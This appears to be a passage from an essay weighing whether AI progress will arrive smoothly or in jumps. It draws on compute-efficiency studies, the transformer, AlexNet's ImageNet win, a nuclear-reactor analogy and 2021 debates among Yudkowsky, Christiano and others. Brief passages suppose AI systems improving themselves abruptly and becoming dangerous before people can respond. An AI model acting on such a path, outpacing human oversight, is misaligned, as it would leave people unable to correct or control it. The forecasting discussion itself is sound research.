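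The averaging argument is still partly right. A measure that adds up many independent gains will rise steadily as long as none of them dominates, and a step of a given size equals less time's worth of ordinary progress in a field that moves faster. The commenter with the two-parameter model added that someone with a unique insight still has to work through many fiddly details, so the insight reaches the world as a series of smaller improvements. Hanson had made much the same point in his 2019 interview. But neither averaging nor fiddly details guarantee that the largest discoveries in AI are small, so we have to look at the discoveries themselves to find out.

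### What the long averages show

The older evidence favours gradual progress. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) cites Katja Grace's 2013 survey of progress in chess, Go, physics simulation and two kinds of mathematical problem-solving. Grace found that better algorithms contributed roughly 50 to 100 per cent as much as better hardware, and that the improvements tended to be incremental, forming a fairly smooth curve over years. She warned that her estimates were probably optimistic, because people notice and measure the problems on which progress is fast.

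In a wider survey of more than 100 families of algorithms, Sherry and Thompson (2021) found less even progress. Many families had stagnated while others had improved massively. For problems of moderate size, between 30 and 43 per cent of the families had improved faster than hardware. An average across all of computer science would hide these differences, so it would be little help in forecasting progress in any one family.

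The standard estimate for language models comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues' *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). They fitted a formula to results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. In the formula, a model makes fewer errors if it has more parameters (the adjustable numbers that it learns) or more training text, and each year of better methods has the same effect as a fixed percentage increase in both. They found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of five to 14 months. Over the nine years from 2014, this compounds to a gain of about 22,000 times. They did not observe a gain that large, or even one of 10,000 times, between any two models in their data.

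They also estimated the contribution of the transformer, the 2017 network design that nearly all later language models use. A developer with an older design would have needed about 7.2 times as much compute to match it, though the confidence interval runs from 3.3 to 45.7. Efficiency gains multiply, so researchers compare them on a logarithmic scale, where a tenfold gain counts as half of a hundredfold gain. On this scale, the transformer accounts for about 20 per cent of the progress, or nearly two years' worth.

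If that is right, the most important design change of the period was a modest step, and the second premise looks sound. But the formula assumes that methods improve at a constant yearly rate, so the curve is smooth partly because of that assumption. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their approach can't reliably measure progress over short periods or the size of particular innovations. When they let the rate change once, it differed markedly before and after the start of 2017, but little for the other years they tried. The transformer was introduced in 2017, but they had too little data to draw a firm conclusion from the result.

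Ho and his co-authors attribute 60 to 95 per cent of the improvement in performance to larger models and more data, and the rest to better algorithms. The law of large numbers can explain only why the gains from algorithms were steady. Models and data grew steadily because companies raised their spending steadily.

### Two changes behind most of the gains

Controlled experiments suggest that progress was much more uneven. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to reconstruct the 22,000-fold gain from individual improvements. They began with ablations, experiments that remove or replace one component of a system to measure its contribution. They swapped individual components of a small transformer for older versions and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same accuracy.

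Most of the components saved little. Changes to the optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the network during training), the normalization of signals inside the network and the other parts the team tested each saved less than a factor of two. The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the individual gains gives a 21.7-fold improvement over the LSTM, the leading design for language before the transformer, but the team measured only a 7.9-fold improvement from all the changes together. Anyone who treats many small discoveries as independent will therefore overestimate their combined effect.

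Adding published estimates for improvements they hadn't tested, such as better training data, brought the total to about 76-fold. The 22,000-fold gain is still nearly 300 times larger. To look for the missing gains, Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers and LSTMs at a range of sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grew with compute. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach one level of accuracy and 29 times as much to reach a stricter one.

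The reason is that the two designs improve at different rates as compute increases. The part of the error that training can remove shrinks as a power of compute, with an exponent of 0.093 for the transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. The ratio of these exponents determines how much more compute an LSTM needs to keep up when a transformer receives ten times as much.

0.093 ÷ 0.067 ≈ 1.39

10 to the power 1.39 ≈ 24 times as much compute for the LSTM

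24 ÷ 10 = 2.4

Every tenfold increase in the transformer's compute therefore multiplies its advantage by about 2.4. Most of the smaller improvements showed no such pattern. A modern transformer and one with four older components improved at almost the same rate, so updating those components helped small models about as much as large ones.

The team identified one other change whose value depended on scale. A rule from 2020 told developers to spend most of any extra compute on a larger model. A rule from 2022, known as Chinchilla after the model that introduced it, told them to increase the model and its training data equally. At the compute budgets of 2023, the estimated gains were:

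- 352-fold from the switch to the transformer
- 3.7-fold from the Chinchilla rule
- 2.6-fold from all the other improvements together

The product is about 3,360. On the logarithmic scale, the transformer alone accounts for 72 per cent of it, and the transformer and the Chinchilla rule together account for 88 per cent. These shares cover only the gains that the team could trace. If the true total were 22,000 and all the missing gains came from small improvements that nobody has yet measured, the two large changes would still account for roughly 70 per cent.

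The transformer's share is much larger here than the 20 per cent in the earlier estimate because Ho and his co-authors treated the transformer's advantage as nearly constant and credited the remaining gains to the passage of time. Compute budgets also grew every year over that period, so a transformer advantage that grows with compute would have looked to them like a steady flow of new ideas. They had warned that their extrapolation ignored this kind of dependence on scale.

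The size of the effect is much less certain than its existence. Gundlach and his co-authors trained models with at most 29 million parameters and extrapolated the trends to budgets many thousands of times larger. When they changed the gap between the two exponents by 25 per cent in either direction but held the small-scale results fixed, the total gain ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. When they let those results vary too, it ranged from 17-fold to 2.16 million-fold. The transformer and the Chinchilla rule accounted for most of the gain in every variation. But few people have studied how to train very large LSTMs, and better settings might narrow their gap with transformers.

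The field also never experienced a 352-fold jump, because nobody was training LSTMs with 2023 budgets. For 2017 budgets, Gundlach and his co-authors put the transformer's advantage at about 77-fold, and they cite another estimate of 20 to 50 times. At the average pace of one halving in required compute every eight months, gains of 20 to 77 times equal roughly three to four years of progress. The true number of years may be higher, because the average includes the transformer's own contribution and progress before it was probably slower. It may also be lower, because the LSTM in the experiments was a plain design available in 2012, and researchers may have closed some of the gap before 2017. A jump of this size is well below AI Impacts' ten-year threshold.

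### The contribution of better data

More recent work suggests that both teams may have partly misidentified the source of progress. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) argues that much of the progress researchers attribute to algorithms comes from better training text. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested the idea on a small scale. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one published recipe for building a model and one public collection of text, then trained models on different combinations of recipe and text. They scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks.

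At Patel and Han's largest budget, the improvement in data from 2019 to 2025 was worth 12 times as much compute, and the improvement in model recipes was worth 3.7 times as much. The two gains overlapped heavily when measured in compute. Together they were worth about 15 times as much compute over the six years, or 1.57 times a year, whereas multiplying 12 by 3.7 gives 44.

This is consistent with the finding that the transformer mattered most, because the oldest recipe in the comparison, OpenAI's GPT-2, was already a transformer. The comparison covers the years after that large step, when better recipes saved only about 20 per cent of the compute each year. We would expect this if a crowded field refines a design through many small changes.

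The data gains look incremental too. The collection from 2019 contained about nine billion tokens (words or pieces of words) from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for. Later teams gathered text from the whole web and trained programs to pick out the pages that improve models. Patel and Han report Ryan Greenblatt's observation that many of these improvements look like the kind that automated researchers could simply test, for example by training models on different data and comparing the results. If such testing is enough to find them, more researchers, human or automated, should make progress steadier. But the experiment compared whole collections of text, so it can't show whether most of the gain came from one clever filter or many small ones.

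Patel and Han also warn against concluding that work on models mattered little. Small models benefit most from carefully chosen text, and theirs were very small. Much research on model design aims to keep training stable as models grow, which lets developers use compute they would otherwise waste. Almost none of this benefit appears in an experiment with a small, fixed budget.

Epoch AI, the research organisation where Ho and several of his co-authors worked, now accepts that its earlier estimates may not have measured what it thought. In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, it says that most of the progress may have come from better data, and that much of the measured gain may have come from scaling up a handful of changes. Agreement between estimates of the yearly rate doesn't resolve the matter. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three that imply halving times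 of eight, six and seven and a half months, and argues that these similar figures reflect completely different developments. Two concern the cost of training a model, and the third concerns the cost of running one, which in the author's view has fallen mainly because developers train small models to imitate large ones.

### How a few large ideas can produce a smooth curve

If one design change accounts for most of the gains, averaging can't explain why the record looks so even, because there were too few large changes to average. Increased spending on compute is the more likely reason. The compute budgets of notable models grew about 4.1-fold a year, and the transformer's advantage grew with them. Gundlach and his co-authors estimate that, with compute growing at this rate, the transformer's efficiency relative to the LSTM rises by about 63 per cent a year even if nobody discovers anything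 new. The same series of models shows no efficiency gain relative to an ordinary transformer.

A smooth trend is therefore poor evidence of a steady supply of ideas. Another commenter made a similar point in 2021 about Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a computer chip. The commenter recalled the chip designer Jim Keller describing it as a series of techniques, each of which worked over a certain range and then had to be replaced. Large ideas may keep a trend going without appearing as jumps in it.

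This supports the smoothing argument's conclusion but weakens its second premise. Gundlach and his co-authors conclude that progress in algorithms is more punctuated than the trends suggest, with long periods of refinement between rare changes of design. The performance of the best models could still rise gradually, because developers needed years to afford the compute that made the transformer so valuable. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers the extreme case in which better algorithms help only as long as there is enough compute to use them. Even a sudden leap in algorithm quality, for instance because AI systems had taken over the research, would then not produce arbitrarily large advances until developers had more compute.

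Reinforcement learning for language models may have followed a similar path. According to *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, it began to work partly because of breakthroughs and partly because ordinary training had made the models good enough to succeed at some tasks by themselves, which gave the method something to reward. An idea that depends on slow improvement elsewhere can't show its full value until that improvement has happened.

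However, this kind of smoothing works only if the idea comes before the compute. The transformer appeared when compute budgets were small, and its advantage grew as they did. If a new design whose advantage also grows with compute appeared now, budgets would be many thousands of times larger, and the first company to train it at full scale could get most of the gain at once. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* treats the importance of methods like these as weak evidence that we can't infer the future scale of algorithmic progress from the past.

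Developers normally test new ideas on small models first, which would give some warning. But a method whose value depends on scale may look unimpressive in those tests. Gundlach and his co-authors raise the possibility of algorithms that make small models worse and large ones better. A large field could try such a method, discard it, and find out years later how well it works in large models.

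## Weak early versions, and when a new method overtakes the old

The third premise of the smoothing argument is that a new approach starts out worse than the old one and attracts investment before overtaking it. A method that looks useless until somebody tries it at full scale would be a problem for this premise. Christiano defended the premise most fully in comments under the 2021 transcripts, in reply to the reader who had objected to his confidence.

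The reader thought that turning an idea into a working system takes so much detailed work that the first version is often only slightly better than the state of the art. The best performance would then hardly jump, but its rate of improvement might change. Christiano said that most new approaches begin below the state of the art and need work just to catch up. In a small area, nobody pays attention until the new approach has overtaken the old one. In a big area, people usually notice well before that and start investing sums comparable to those behind the established approach.

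He thought this was true of solar power, fusion, digital computers, self-driving cars and early automobiles. He also included deep learning, which he described in 2021 as useless for almost every task but likely to overtake people and other software at many important tasks fairly soon. In cases like these, an observer could plot two continuous curves and estimate when they would cross. Another commenter with a similar view thought an outsider could pick the winning technology this way at least about three years before it transformed the world.

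Christiano had already applied the idea to AI and human workers in the September session with Yudkowsky. He expected a fairly rapid change of slope at the crossover, because total output is the sum of a slow-growing part and a fast-growing part (Yudkowsky and Christiano). If people's output grows by 3 per cent a year and AI's doubles every year, the total grows by about 4 per cent a year when AI produces a hundredth of it, 13 per cent when AI produces a tenth, and more than 50 per cent when AI produces half. AI's share takes about seven years to rise from a hundredth to a half.

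He also asked why AI would overtake human researchers only once it could double its abilities in ten seconds, rather than when doubling them took about a year. He said human culture overtook biological evolution when the two were about equally fast, not when culture was infinitely fast. Yudkowsky asked in reply when exactly in prehistory the two had been equally fast.

All this depends on when somebody builds the first version. Christiano accepted that a competitor that improves faster than the others can win by a wide margin if it enters late, but he expected people to usually enter while the new approach was still slightly worse than the old one. He and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether Codex, OpenAI's program for writing code, had entered that early. Yudkowsky thought it had appeared suddenly at a surprisingly high level, though he was comparing it with earlier products and not with prototypes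 inside OpenAI. Christiano thought the first version was almost useless and would get steadily better as the models grew.

### Why two smooth curves can still surprise people

The reader accepted much of this but denied that it made AI predictable. A new approach is unlikely to appear in any particular year, so next year's progress is fairly easy to forecast. But if the chance is 7 per cent each year, a new approach has about an even chance of appearing within ten years. People can plot its progress once it exists, but every forecast made before then will have assumed the wrong rate of progress.

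Another commenter gave the example of horses. People bred them for speed for thousands of years, and the fastest now approach the top speed of a cheetah. Anyone who had forecast the future of transport or war from the progress of horse breeding would have missed cars and aircraft. Christiano agreed, saying that there are usually several ways to do something and the one that improves faster often overtakes the others. The car fits both his account and the commenter's, since early cars were poor and improved in public view, but nobody could have plotted their progress before they existed.

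It is unclear how often a new idea changes the slope of a trend. One commenter had the impression that apparently new ideas often just continue an existing exponential trend, but had no good source for this. The transformer may be an example, since its advantage grew with compute budgets.

The reader also questioned which measure of progress to watch. A technology goes from a theoretical idea to a proof of concept, then to a system that beats the state of the art in the laboratory, and finally to a commercial product. It can overtake its rivals in the laboratory years before it overtakes them in the market. If AI becomes dangerous at the laboratory stage, people who track only sales figures will get no warning from them.

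The reader gave several reasons to expect this. The distance from idea to working system is shorter in software than elsewhere, because processors and operating systems handle many of the details. Commercial programs need user interfaces and connections to other software, which an AI acting on its own might not need. Companies also have to make a product do what its users want, and an AI could be dangerous because its makers had not yet managed that. Regulation delays products further. Yudkowsky's example was a company whose technology could have driven a car safely, but whose AI destroys the world a few years before regulators would have approved the car.

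However, the reader conceded that the first AGI might run extremely slowly, leaving developers a lot of work to do before it mattered. Another commenter argued that AI is dangerous only if it is intelligent enough to produce billions of dollars of value, so a new paradigm could not become dangerous while it was worth very little. That potential value gives investors a strong reason to look for promising prototypes. But danger could still arrive before a product is on sale, so the warning may have to come from laboratory results.

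### An illustration: crossing curves and spare compute

Large investors can also change the curves themselves. The following numbers are invented to illustrate how.

Suppose an old method's performance doubles every year. A new method starts at 5 per cent of the old one's level but quadruples every year, so it doubles relative to the old method every year.

To overtake: 100 ÷ 5 = 20, and 2 to the power 4.3 ≈ 20, so 4.3 years

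To reach 25 per cent of the old level: 25 ÷ 5 = 5, and 2 to the power 2.3 ≈ 5, so 2.3 years

If people notice the new method when it reaches 25 per cent of the old method's level, they have two years of warning before it overtakes the old one. But if its backers give it ten times as much compute at that moment, and its output is proportional to compute, it jumps straight to 2.5 times the old method's level without that warning.

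| Year | Old method | New method | New method with ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 5 | |
| 1 | 200 | 20 | |
| 2 | 400 | 80 | |
| 2.3 | 500 | 125 | 1,250 |
| 3 | 800 | 320 | 3,200 |
| 4 | 1,600 | 1,280 | 12,800 |
| 5 | 3,200 | 5,120 | 51,200 |

The jump is small by AI Impacts' standards, because the old method would have needed only 1.3 years to improve 2.5-fold. The loss of two years' warning matters more, as does the earlier change in the rate of progress. By year 3 the new method is four times as good as the old one, but without the extra compute it would have been less than half as good.

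Yudkowsky had something like this in mind in September 2021. He thought an earlier, slightly worse AI might not excite a company's board into spending $100 million on scaling up. He imagined developers giving a promising system ten times the computing time or, in another passage, a hundred times. In the illustration, a hundredfold increase would take the new method to 25 times the old level, a jump of 4.6 years' progress.

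When backers scale up a new method, the record jumps if the method's level relative to the old one just beforehand, multiplied by the factor by which they increase its compute, is more than one. If they increase its compute tenfold, there is no jump as long as they act before the new method reaches 10 per cent of the old one's level. If they act at the very start, they raise it from 5 to 50 per cent of that level, and it overtakes the old method a year later.

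A well-funded field can therefore either lengthen or shorten the warning. With more people watching, somebody may notice the new method when it reaches 5 per cent of the old method's level instead of 25 per cent, which gives 4.3 years of warning instead of two. But the field also has more compute to move onto the new method once it looks promising, and then even early notice gives only a year of warning.

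Christiano's account implies that the second number will be small, because backers will have been raising their investment all along. But a company that owns many chips can give a new method ten times as much compute without new investment by moving chips from the old one, and a larger industry has more chips to move.

The illustration assumes that output is proportional to compute, which exaggerates the effect on many measures. In Gundlach and colleagues' experiments with language models, a tenfold increase in compute removed only about 19 per cent of the error that training can remove. A large training run also takes time, and a method that works in a small model may need changes before it works in a big one. But a method whose advantage grows with scale would gain more on its rivals than the illustration suggests.

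Ngo raised a further limit with Yudkowsky, saying that it was difficult in 2021 to improve a neural network by giving it more compute while it was running. Yudkowsky replied that designs which have trouble using more compute are therefore likely to need better replacements, and that somebody would plausibly invent these before AGI. Reasoning models, which can use more compute by working longer on a problem, have since weakened Ngo's objection.

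### Thresholds

A new method might also improve abruptly without extra compute if it crosses a threshold below which it achieves very little. Yudkowsky's example was the Chicago reactor, which behaved very differently with a multiplication factor just above one than with a factor just below one.

The physics makes clear what kind of change this is. Craig (2006), in *Criticality and time constants*, gives a formula for the number of neutrons after a given time:

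N(t) = N₀ × e^((k − 1)t/τ)

Here N₀ is the starting number, k is the multiplication factor, and τ is the average lifetime of a neutron in the reactor, about a thousandth of a second. The number of neutrons grows about 22,000-fold in one second with a factor of 1.01, Craig's example, and in ten seconds with Yudkowsky's 1.001.

The growth rate depends smoothly on k and passes through zero when k equals one. At that threshold the number of neutrons stops shrinking and starts to grow without a jump, slowly at first if k is only just above one. Exponential growth then turns this change in growth rate into an enormous difference in the number of neutrons. People who watched only the reactor's power would see almost nothing and then a great deal, but they could see the threshold coming if they measured k.

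Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago did measure it. According to *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, on the website for Yudkowsky's co-written book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they had worked out in advance what would happen, and they raised the factor to 1.0006 and stopped. A small share of the neutrons from fission emerge late, and as long as the chain reaction depends on these, it grows slowly enough for people to control. If the team had gone about 0.65 per cent further, the reaction would no longer have needed the late neutrons and the pile would have exploded. Yudkowsky's factor of 1.001 is within the controllable range, so a real pile with that factor would grow much more slowly than the simple formula suggests. But the range is very narrow, and Fermi's team could stay inside it only because they had a theory they could use to calculate where it ended, whereas nobody has a comparable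 theory of AI that improves itself.

A reader of the transcript questioned the analogy on other grounds. In a reactor, the arrangement of the fuel sets the multiplication factor, and the neutrons multiply without changing it. In the simplest models of self-improvement, intelligence both grows and determines how fast it grows. The reader thought fire was a better comparison, because a fire needs a certain amount of heat to keep going and then produces more heat.

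Christiano's own picture of self-improvement has no threshold but still ends abruptly. He imagined AI making the whole field twice as fast, then twice as fast again after perhaps six months, and again after another three. If each interval were half as long as the one before, the intervals would add up to a year:

6 + 3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + … = 12 months

No real process could continue like this indefinitely, but the first few doublings would leave people little time to respond.

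Small technical details can also create thresholds. Yudkowsky imagined an AI system that starts to work only once its makers learn of one technique, such as batch normalization, which keeps the signals inside a network within a steady range. Christiano said that this would happen all the time to individual projects but not to the state of the art, because the leading projects have already found the easy improvements. His reply is less reassuring about techniques that nobody has discovered yet.

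Yudkowsky told Ngo that complicated systems often contain thresholds as well as smooth functions, and that people imagine a smooth history for AI only because they don't yet know the details. He said human history contained one such threshold, in communication or culture, and he expected some strange ones in the history of AI too. Ngo replied that people will fill the gaps in what AI can do. He argued that culture was a sharp threshold for humans because there was no other intelligent species from which we could have learned it gradually.

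Suppose machines do part of a job instantly and for free, and a person does the rest. When the machines can do half the work, each person produces twice as much as before. At 90 per cent, each person produces ten times as much, and at 99 per cent, a hundred times. A machine that would be useless alone because it fails at one step in ten is very valuable alongside a person, so large economic effects arrive before full automation.

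The same arithmetic shows a weakness in the reply. The closer machines come to doing everything, the more the remaining human work limits them, and automating the last of it produces the largest gain. Christiano's 2018 essay claimed that by the time people leave a process completely, they will be adding only modestly to its output. For that to be true, machines must already be able to do the last steps, if somewhat worse than people. Yudkowsky thought the claim poorly described how cars replaced horses or how programs surpassed people at Go. Gap-filling also works badly when the gaps appear without warning, as in Yudkowsky's example of the driverless car.

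Yudkowsky accepted part of Ngo's point and used it to support his own view. He expected that before AGI, industries would still consist mostly of people, with AI doing one thing well. Their owners would take the profits and not attempt anything more ambitious. He thought weak AI would lack the range of abilities needed to do entirely new things, which was one reason he expected little effect on world output until AGI no longer needed the human economy. If he is right, people will make the economic effects of weak AI more gradual, but this won't make the arrival of AI that no longer needs them any more gradual.

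### AlexNet and the years before it

In image recognition, a new method overtook an older one, and the scores were published. In the ImageNet contest, which ran from 2010 to 2017, every team trained its program on the same set of about 1.2 million labelled photographs in 1,000 categories. The programs then made five guesses about each new picture, and the error rate was the share of pictures for which all five were wrong. The organisers' history, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), lists the teams and their results. Dotan and Milli report in *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2019) that nobody entered a deep learning system in the first two years.

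| Year | Teams | Entries using deep learning | Winning error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 11 | None | 28.2% |
| 2011 | 4 | None | 25.8% |
| 2012 | 6 | One | 16.4% |
| 2013 | 24 | The vast majority | 11.7% |
| 2014 | 36 | Almost all | 6.7% |

The only deep learning entry in 2012 was AlexNet, by three researchers at the University of Toronto. The runner-up had an error rate of 26.2 per cent, slightly worse than the previous year's winner, so the older methods had stopped improving on this test. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2013), in *Detecting avocados to zucchinis*, found that AlexNet beat the runner-up in nearly all categories, so its lead did not depend on a few easy kinds of picture.

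AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* measures the jump with the group's usual method:

(25.8 − 16.4) ÷ (28.2 − 25.8) ≈ 3.9 years of progress at the earlier rate

3.9 − 1 year that actually passed ≈ a jump of 3 years

The jump is four years if we plot the logarithm of the error and six if we plot its reciprocal. These scales are arguably fairer, since cutting the error from 2 to 1 per cent is harder than cutting it from 50 to 49 per cent. None of the figures is precise, because the earlier trend consists of two contests. All of them are below AI Impacts' ten-year threshold. But Christiano had named image recognition as a field with many researchers and no big jumps, and a jump of three to six years is large for such a field.

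The faster improvement after 2012 put the record much further ahead of the old trend than the jump in 2012 did. According to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), the winning error fell to 3.57 per cent in 2015, below the roughly 5 per cent that a trained person achieves, and to 2.25 per cent in 2017. The error fell by 8.5 per cent between the first two contests, and by an average of 33 per cent a year from 2012 to 2017. At the earlier rate, programs would have matched AlexNet in about 2016 and the 2017 winner in about 2038. The record in 2017 was therefore about 21 years ahead of the old trend, and the 2012 jump accounts for only about four of those years.

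Dotan and Milli report that a team led by Jürgen Schmidhuber won four other computer vision contests with deep learning between May 2011 and September 2012. Researchers had also obtained promising results in speech recognition shortly before AlexNet. Anyone following these results had about 16 months' notice that neural networks were beating other methods on some tasks. But ImageNet itself had no earlier, weaker deep learning results from which to plot a trend, because the first deep learning entry was already almost ten percentage points ahead.

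Neural networks had gone through decades of weak early versions, as the third premise would lead us to expect, but the investment came late. Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton later recalled that most computer vision researchers had "largely forsaken" the type of network AlexNet used until AlexNet won. This fits what Christiano said about small areas, since the contest was two years old and had six teams, though computer vision as a whole was not a small area.

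The fourth premise, that rivals copy quickly, has much stronger support. In the 2013 contest, nine teams beat AlexNet's score. The University of Oxford's error fell from 27 to 15.2 per cent in a year, and the University of Amsterdam's from 29.6 to 14.3 per cent.

Few people had invested earlier, partly because the standard tests suited the older methods. Deep learning typically needs more data than its rivals, which often do better on small collections. The leading contest in 2010, PASCAL VOC, had fewer than 20,000 pictures in 20 categories, and ImageNet's own contest began as a side event to it. When ImageNet's creators first described their collection in 2009, sceptics asked why anyone would want thousands of categories when programs couldn't recognise even one kind of object well. Whether deep learning beat the older methods therefore depended on the amount of data as well as the date,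 and researchers who used small collections could not see it overtake them.

AlexNet also shows how existing resources can produce a jump. Its makers used graphics chips to train a network with 60 million adjustable numbers on a collection of pictures already available to every team. They added technical improvements, including a simpler mathematical function between the network's layers, which many researchers consider essential to deep learning's revival. But they reported that faster chips and larger collections of pictures would be enough to improve their results further.

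Other developers acted on this. Dotan and Milli cite an OpenAI analysis which found that the compute used to train leading systems doubled about every two years before 2012 and about every three and a half months afterward, so yearly growth went from 1.4-fold to roughly elevenfold. Companies also wrote software and designed chips specifically for neural networks, which made the approach still more attractive. Dotan and Milli argue that the rise of an approach reinforces itself in this way, and that ImageNet also led researchers to judge methods by how well they do with plentiful data and compute.

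In the illustration with invented numbers, the new method improves at the same rate before and after people notice it, apart from a single burst of compute. In image recognition, however, winning the contest brought in the money that made later progress so fast. A forecaster who plotted neural networks' results in 2011 would have been tracking the right method, but its compute was then growing by only about 40 per cent a year.

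## Deep insights that more researchers may not find sooner

AlexNet won with chips, images and a type of network that other teams could also have used, so a better-funded field would probably have combined them sooner. Critics of the smoothing argument worry more about ideas that almost nobody could have. If a field grows tenfold but gains hardly anyone who could have such an idea, the extra money won't lead to the discovery much sooner, and the idea may still arrive suddenly.

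### Secrets and small groups

The investor Peter Thiel uses the word "secret" for an important truth that few people know and that gives them an advantage. Bensinger brought the term into the 2021 debate in a follow-up discussion with Christiano, Ngo and colleagues. He suspected that Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed about how common secrets are and how much better people get at finding secrets as those secrets become more valuable.

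Bensinger used the Wright brothers as his test case. Perhaps they knew a secret about flight. Or perhaps plenty of people could see aeroplanes were possible but expected to earn little from them, and the brothers succeeded because they cared about something other than money. Christiano said they probably knew a few things that others didn't, but still thought making an invention valuable takes a lot of work, especially in an area that many people have already searched.

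A commenter under the transcript wrote that the Wright brothers knew landing is harder than taking off, so anybody who first learns to fly in a powered aeroplane will probably die. The Wrights practised on a machine without an engine, which they tied to the ground and flew like a kite. A large number of people trying things at random might not find this method, because many of them would not survive to try again. The commenter added that important secrets often stay secret because they are hard to prove. For example, before the first flight, the only way to prove that a heavy machine could fly was to build one.

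Failed experiments in AI rarely hurt anyone, so researchers can try far more ideas than early aviators could. But proving that an idea works can still be expensive, particularly if it works only in large models.

The argument from secrets needs three premises:

1. Some valuable ideas require an understanding that very few researchers have.
2. When a field grows, most of the newcomers lack that understanding.
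3. Once somebody has the idea, a small group can make it work.

Yudkowsky defended the third premise. He agreed that inventions often take a lot of work, but said Christiano also had to assume that the work would cost something like $100 billion, that several parties would invest $10 billion first, and that $10 billion would already buy much of the benefit. He thought an invention sometimes takes 20 or even 200 people, but that core researchers "often don't scale well past 50". He gave no data for this figure.

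Even if a research group can't usefully grow past a certain size, the field can add more groups. Ten thousand researchers could form 200 groups of 50 and try 200 different ideas, which should turn up secrets sooner unless the groups all think alike or nobody in them can recognise the right idea. The size limit matters more after the discovery, because a rival that puts 5,000 people on the idea won't develop it a hundred times faster than the group of 50 that found it. Money therefore does less to help the rival catch up.

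### The Sparse World Hypothesis

Yudkowsky also argued that exceptional people have few near-equals, even among billions. He had heard that Steve Jobs could not find anyone 90 per cent as good as himself to take over Apple, even though Jobs could offer almost unlimited money and status. A company founder had told Yudkowsky that someone who could do 80 per cent of the founder's work would be worth $100 million. Yudkowsky had also spent years writing essays to help younger people acquire his skills faster than he had, and he thought they had largely failed to do so.

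He called his explanation the Sparse World Hypothesis. To become exceptional, a person must pass many thresholds at once before their skills start to compound. Few people pass all of them, so the world contains far fewer such people than you would expect from its population.

Yudkowsky then applied this to AI. There are far fewer AI projects than the billions of humans, and he expected the projects to differ more in design than humans do. If the best people have no near equals, he saw no reason to assume that the best AI project would have any. His argument counts against the claim that somebody will always build a slightly worse system first.

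Shulman thought ordinary statistics could explain people like Jobs. It is hard to find someone who is near the top on several traits at once. Suppose a job requires three independent traits, and one person in a thousand has enough of each:

One trait: 8 billion ÷ 1,000 = 8 million people

Two traits: 8 million ÷ 1,000 = 8,000 people

Three traits: 8,000 ÷ 1,000 = 8 people

Real traits are often correlated, which raises the last number, but the supply still shrinks quickly. Large markets then magnify the differences, because a slightly better manager is worth much more at the head of a huge company. Shulman said that similar data would lead us to expect leading technology makers to be months to a few years ahead of their followers. Rare talent can therefore coexist with fairly short leads.

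Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, gave another explanation. People who enter an area early often keep an advantage over more talented people who arrive later, because they have more experience and know how the area developed. If so, a successor to Jobs would have been hard to find even if many people had his abilities.

Christiano did not think his view implied anything about chief executives. He forecast technology from its past record, and he expected progress in machine learning to become less jumpy as the field grew. Yudkowsky suspected him of choosing where gradualism applied only after seeing the results, and wanted a rule that would have predicted in advance both that technology would progress gradually and that some people would be irreplaceable.

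The evidence for the hypothesis is weak. When Ngo asked for a source on Jobs's search, Yudkowsky said he was relying on his memory of a conversation, and Ngo pointed out that Apple's share price looked very healthy. The inference from people to projects is also doubtful, because companies can copy a published method or hire the people who developed it, even if they can't copy Jobs's taste. Yudkowsky's argument better supports the claim that one person's absence might delay an idea than the claim that rivals could not copy it afterwards.

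### What an efficient field doesn't know

Bensinger's argument does not require rare people. In an efficient market, prices reflect what traders know, and a research field could be similarly efficient if money always went to the most promising known ideas. But he pointed out that new discoveries can surprise traders even in a perfectly efficient market. Efficient funding would show that researchers are following the best path to AGI they know of, but a better one could still be undiscovered.

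Bensinger compared this with the atomic bomb, which required rare materials, many scientists and large factories because of the physics involved. If a bomb had been easier to make, one person might have built it in private, much as the mathematician Andrew Wiles worked secretly for seven years on Fermat's Last Theorem. Suppose an alien had told somebody in 1800 that new physics would one day make city-destroying bombs possible. Bensinger thought that person should have considered a lone inventor less likely to build one than a government, because the inventor would need both unusual knowledge and a way to use it with few resources. But he didn't think the idea of a lone inventor should have seemed absurd.

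He would have understood somebody who put the chance of sudden AGI at 25 per cent and thought Yudkowsky far too confident. He was puzzled by people who lowered it to about 5 per cent merely because AI research was fairly efficient.

### Shah's reply from base rates

Shah answered that we can learn from a regularity without knowing its cause. Suppose that in many other fields, people very rarely discover facts that have large effects immediately. Shah thought it more reasonable to conclude that the pattern probably has some cause, and to expect it to continue until evidence suggests otherwise, than to conclude that every field is different and that we can learn nothing about AI from the others.

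Shah gave the example of Alice, about whom we know only that she has a home in the United States. A random sentence generator has produced the claim that she keeps a fake skeleton hidden in it. The claim isn't evidence about Alice, but we can still put the chance that it's true below 10 per cent, because most people don't have a fake skeleton at home. If we hear that she runs a haunted house every Halloween, we should raise our estimate a lot. Shah reasoned about AI in the same way, starting at about 5 per cent for an enormous jump and seeing no particular detail that should move him far from it.

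In an earlier session with Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky, Bensinger had suggested that the hidden reason might be how hard the world is to understand and exploit. If it were easy, history would contain more world-changing breakthroughs, and AGI would probably have a larger effect too. Such breakthroughs are rare, which suggests that the world is hard, so even a key insight into AI might achieve less than its discoverers hoped. Ngo agreed, though less strongly than he thought Christiano did, and added that the amount of competition among innovators might be another common cause.

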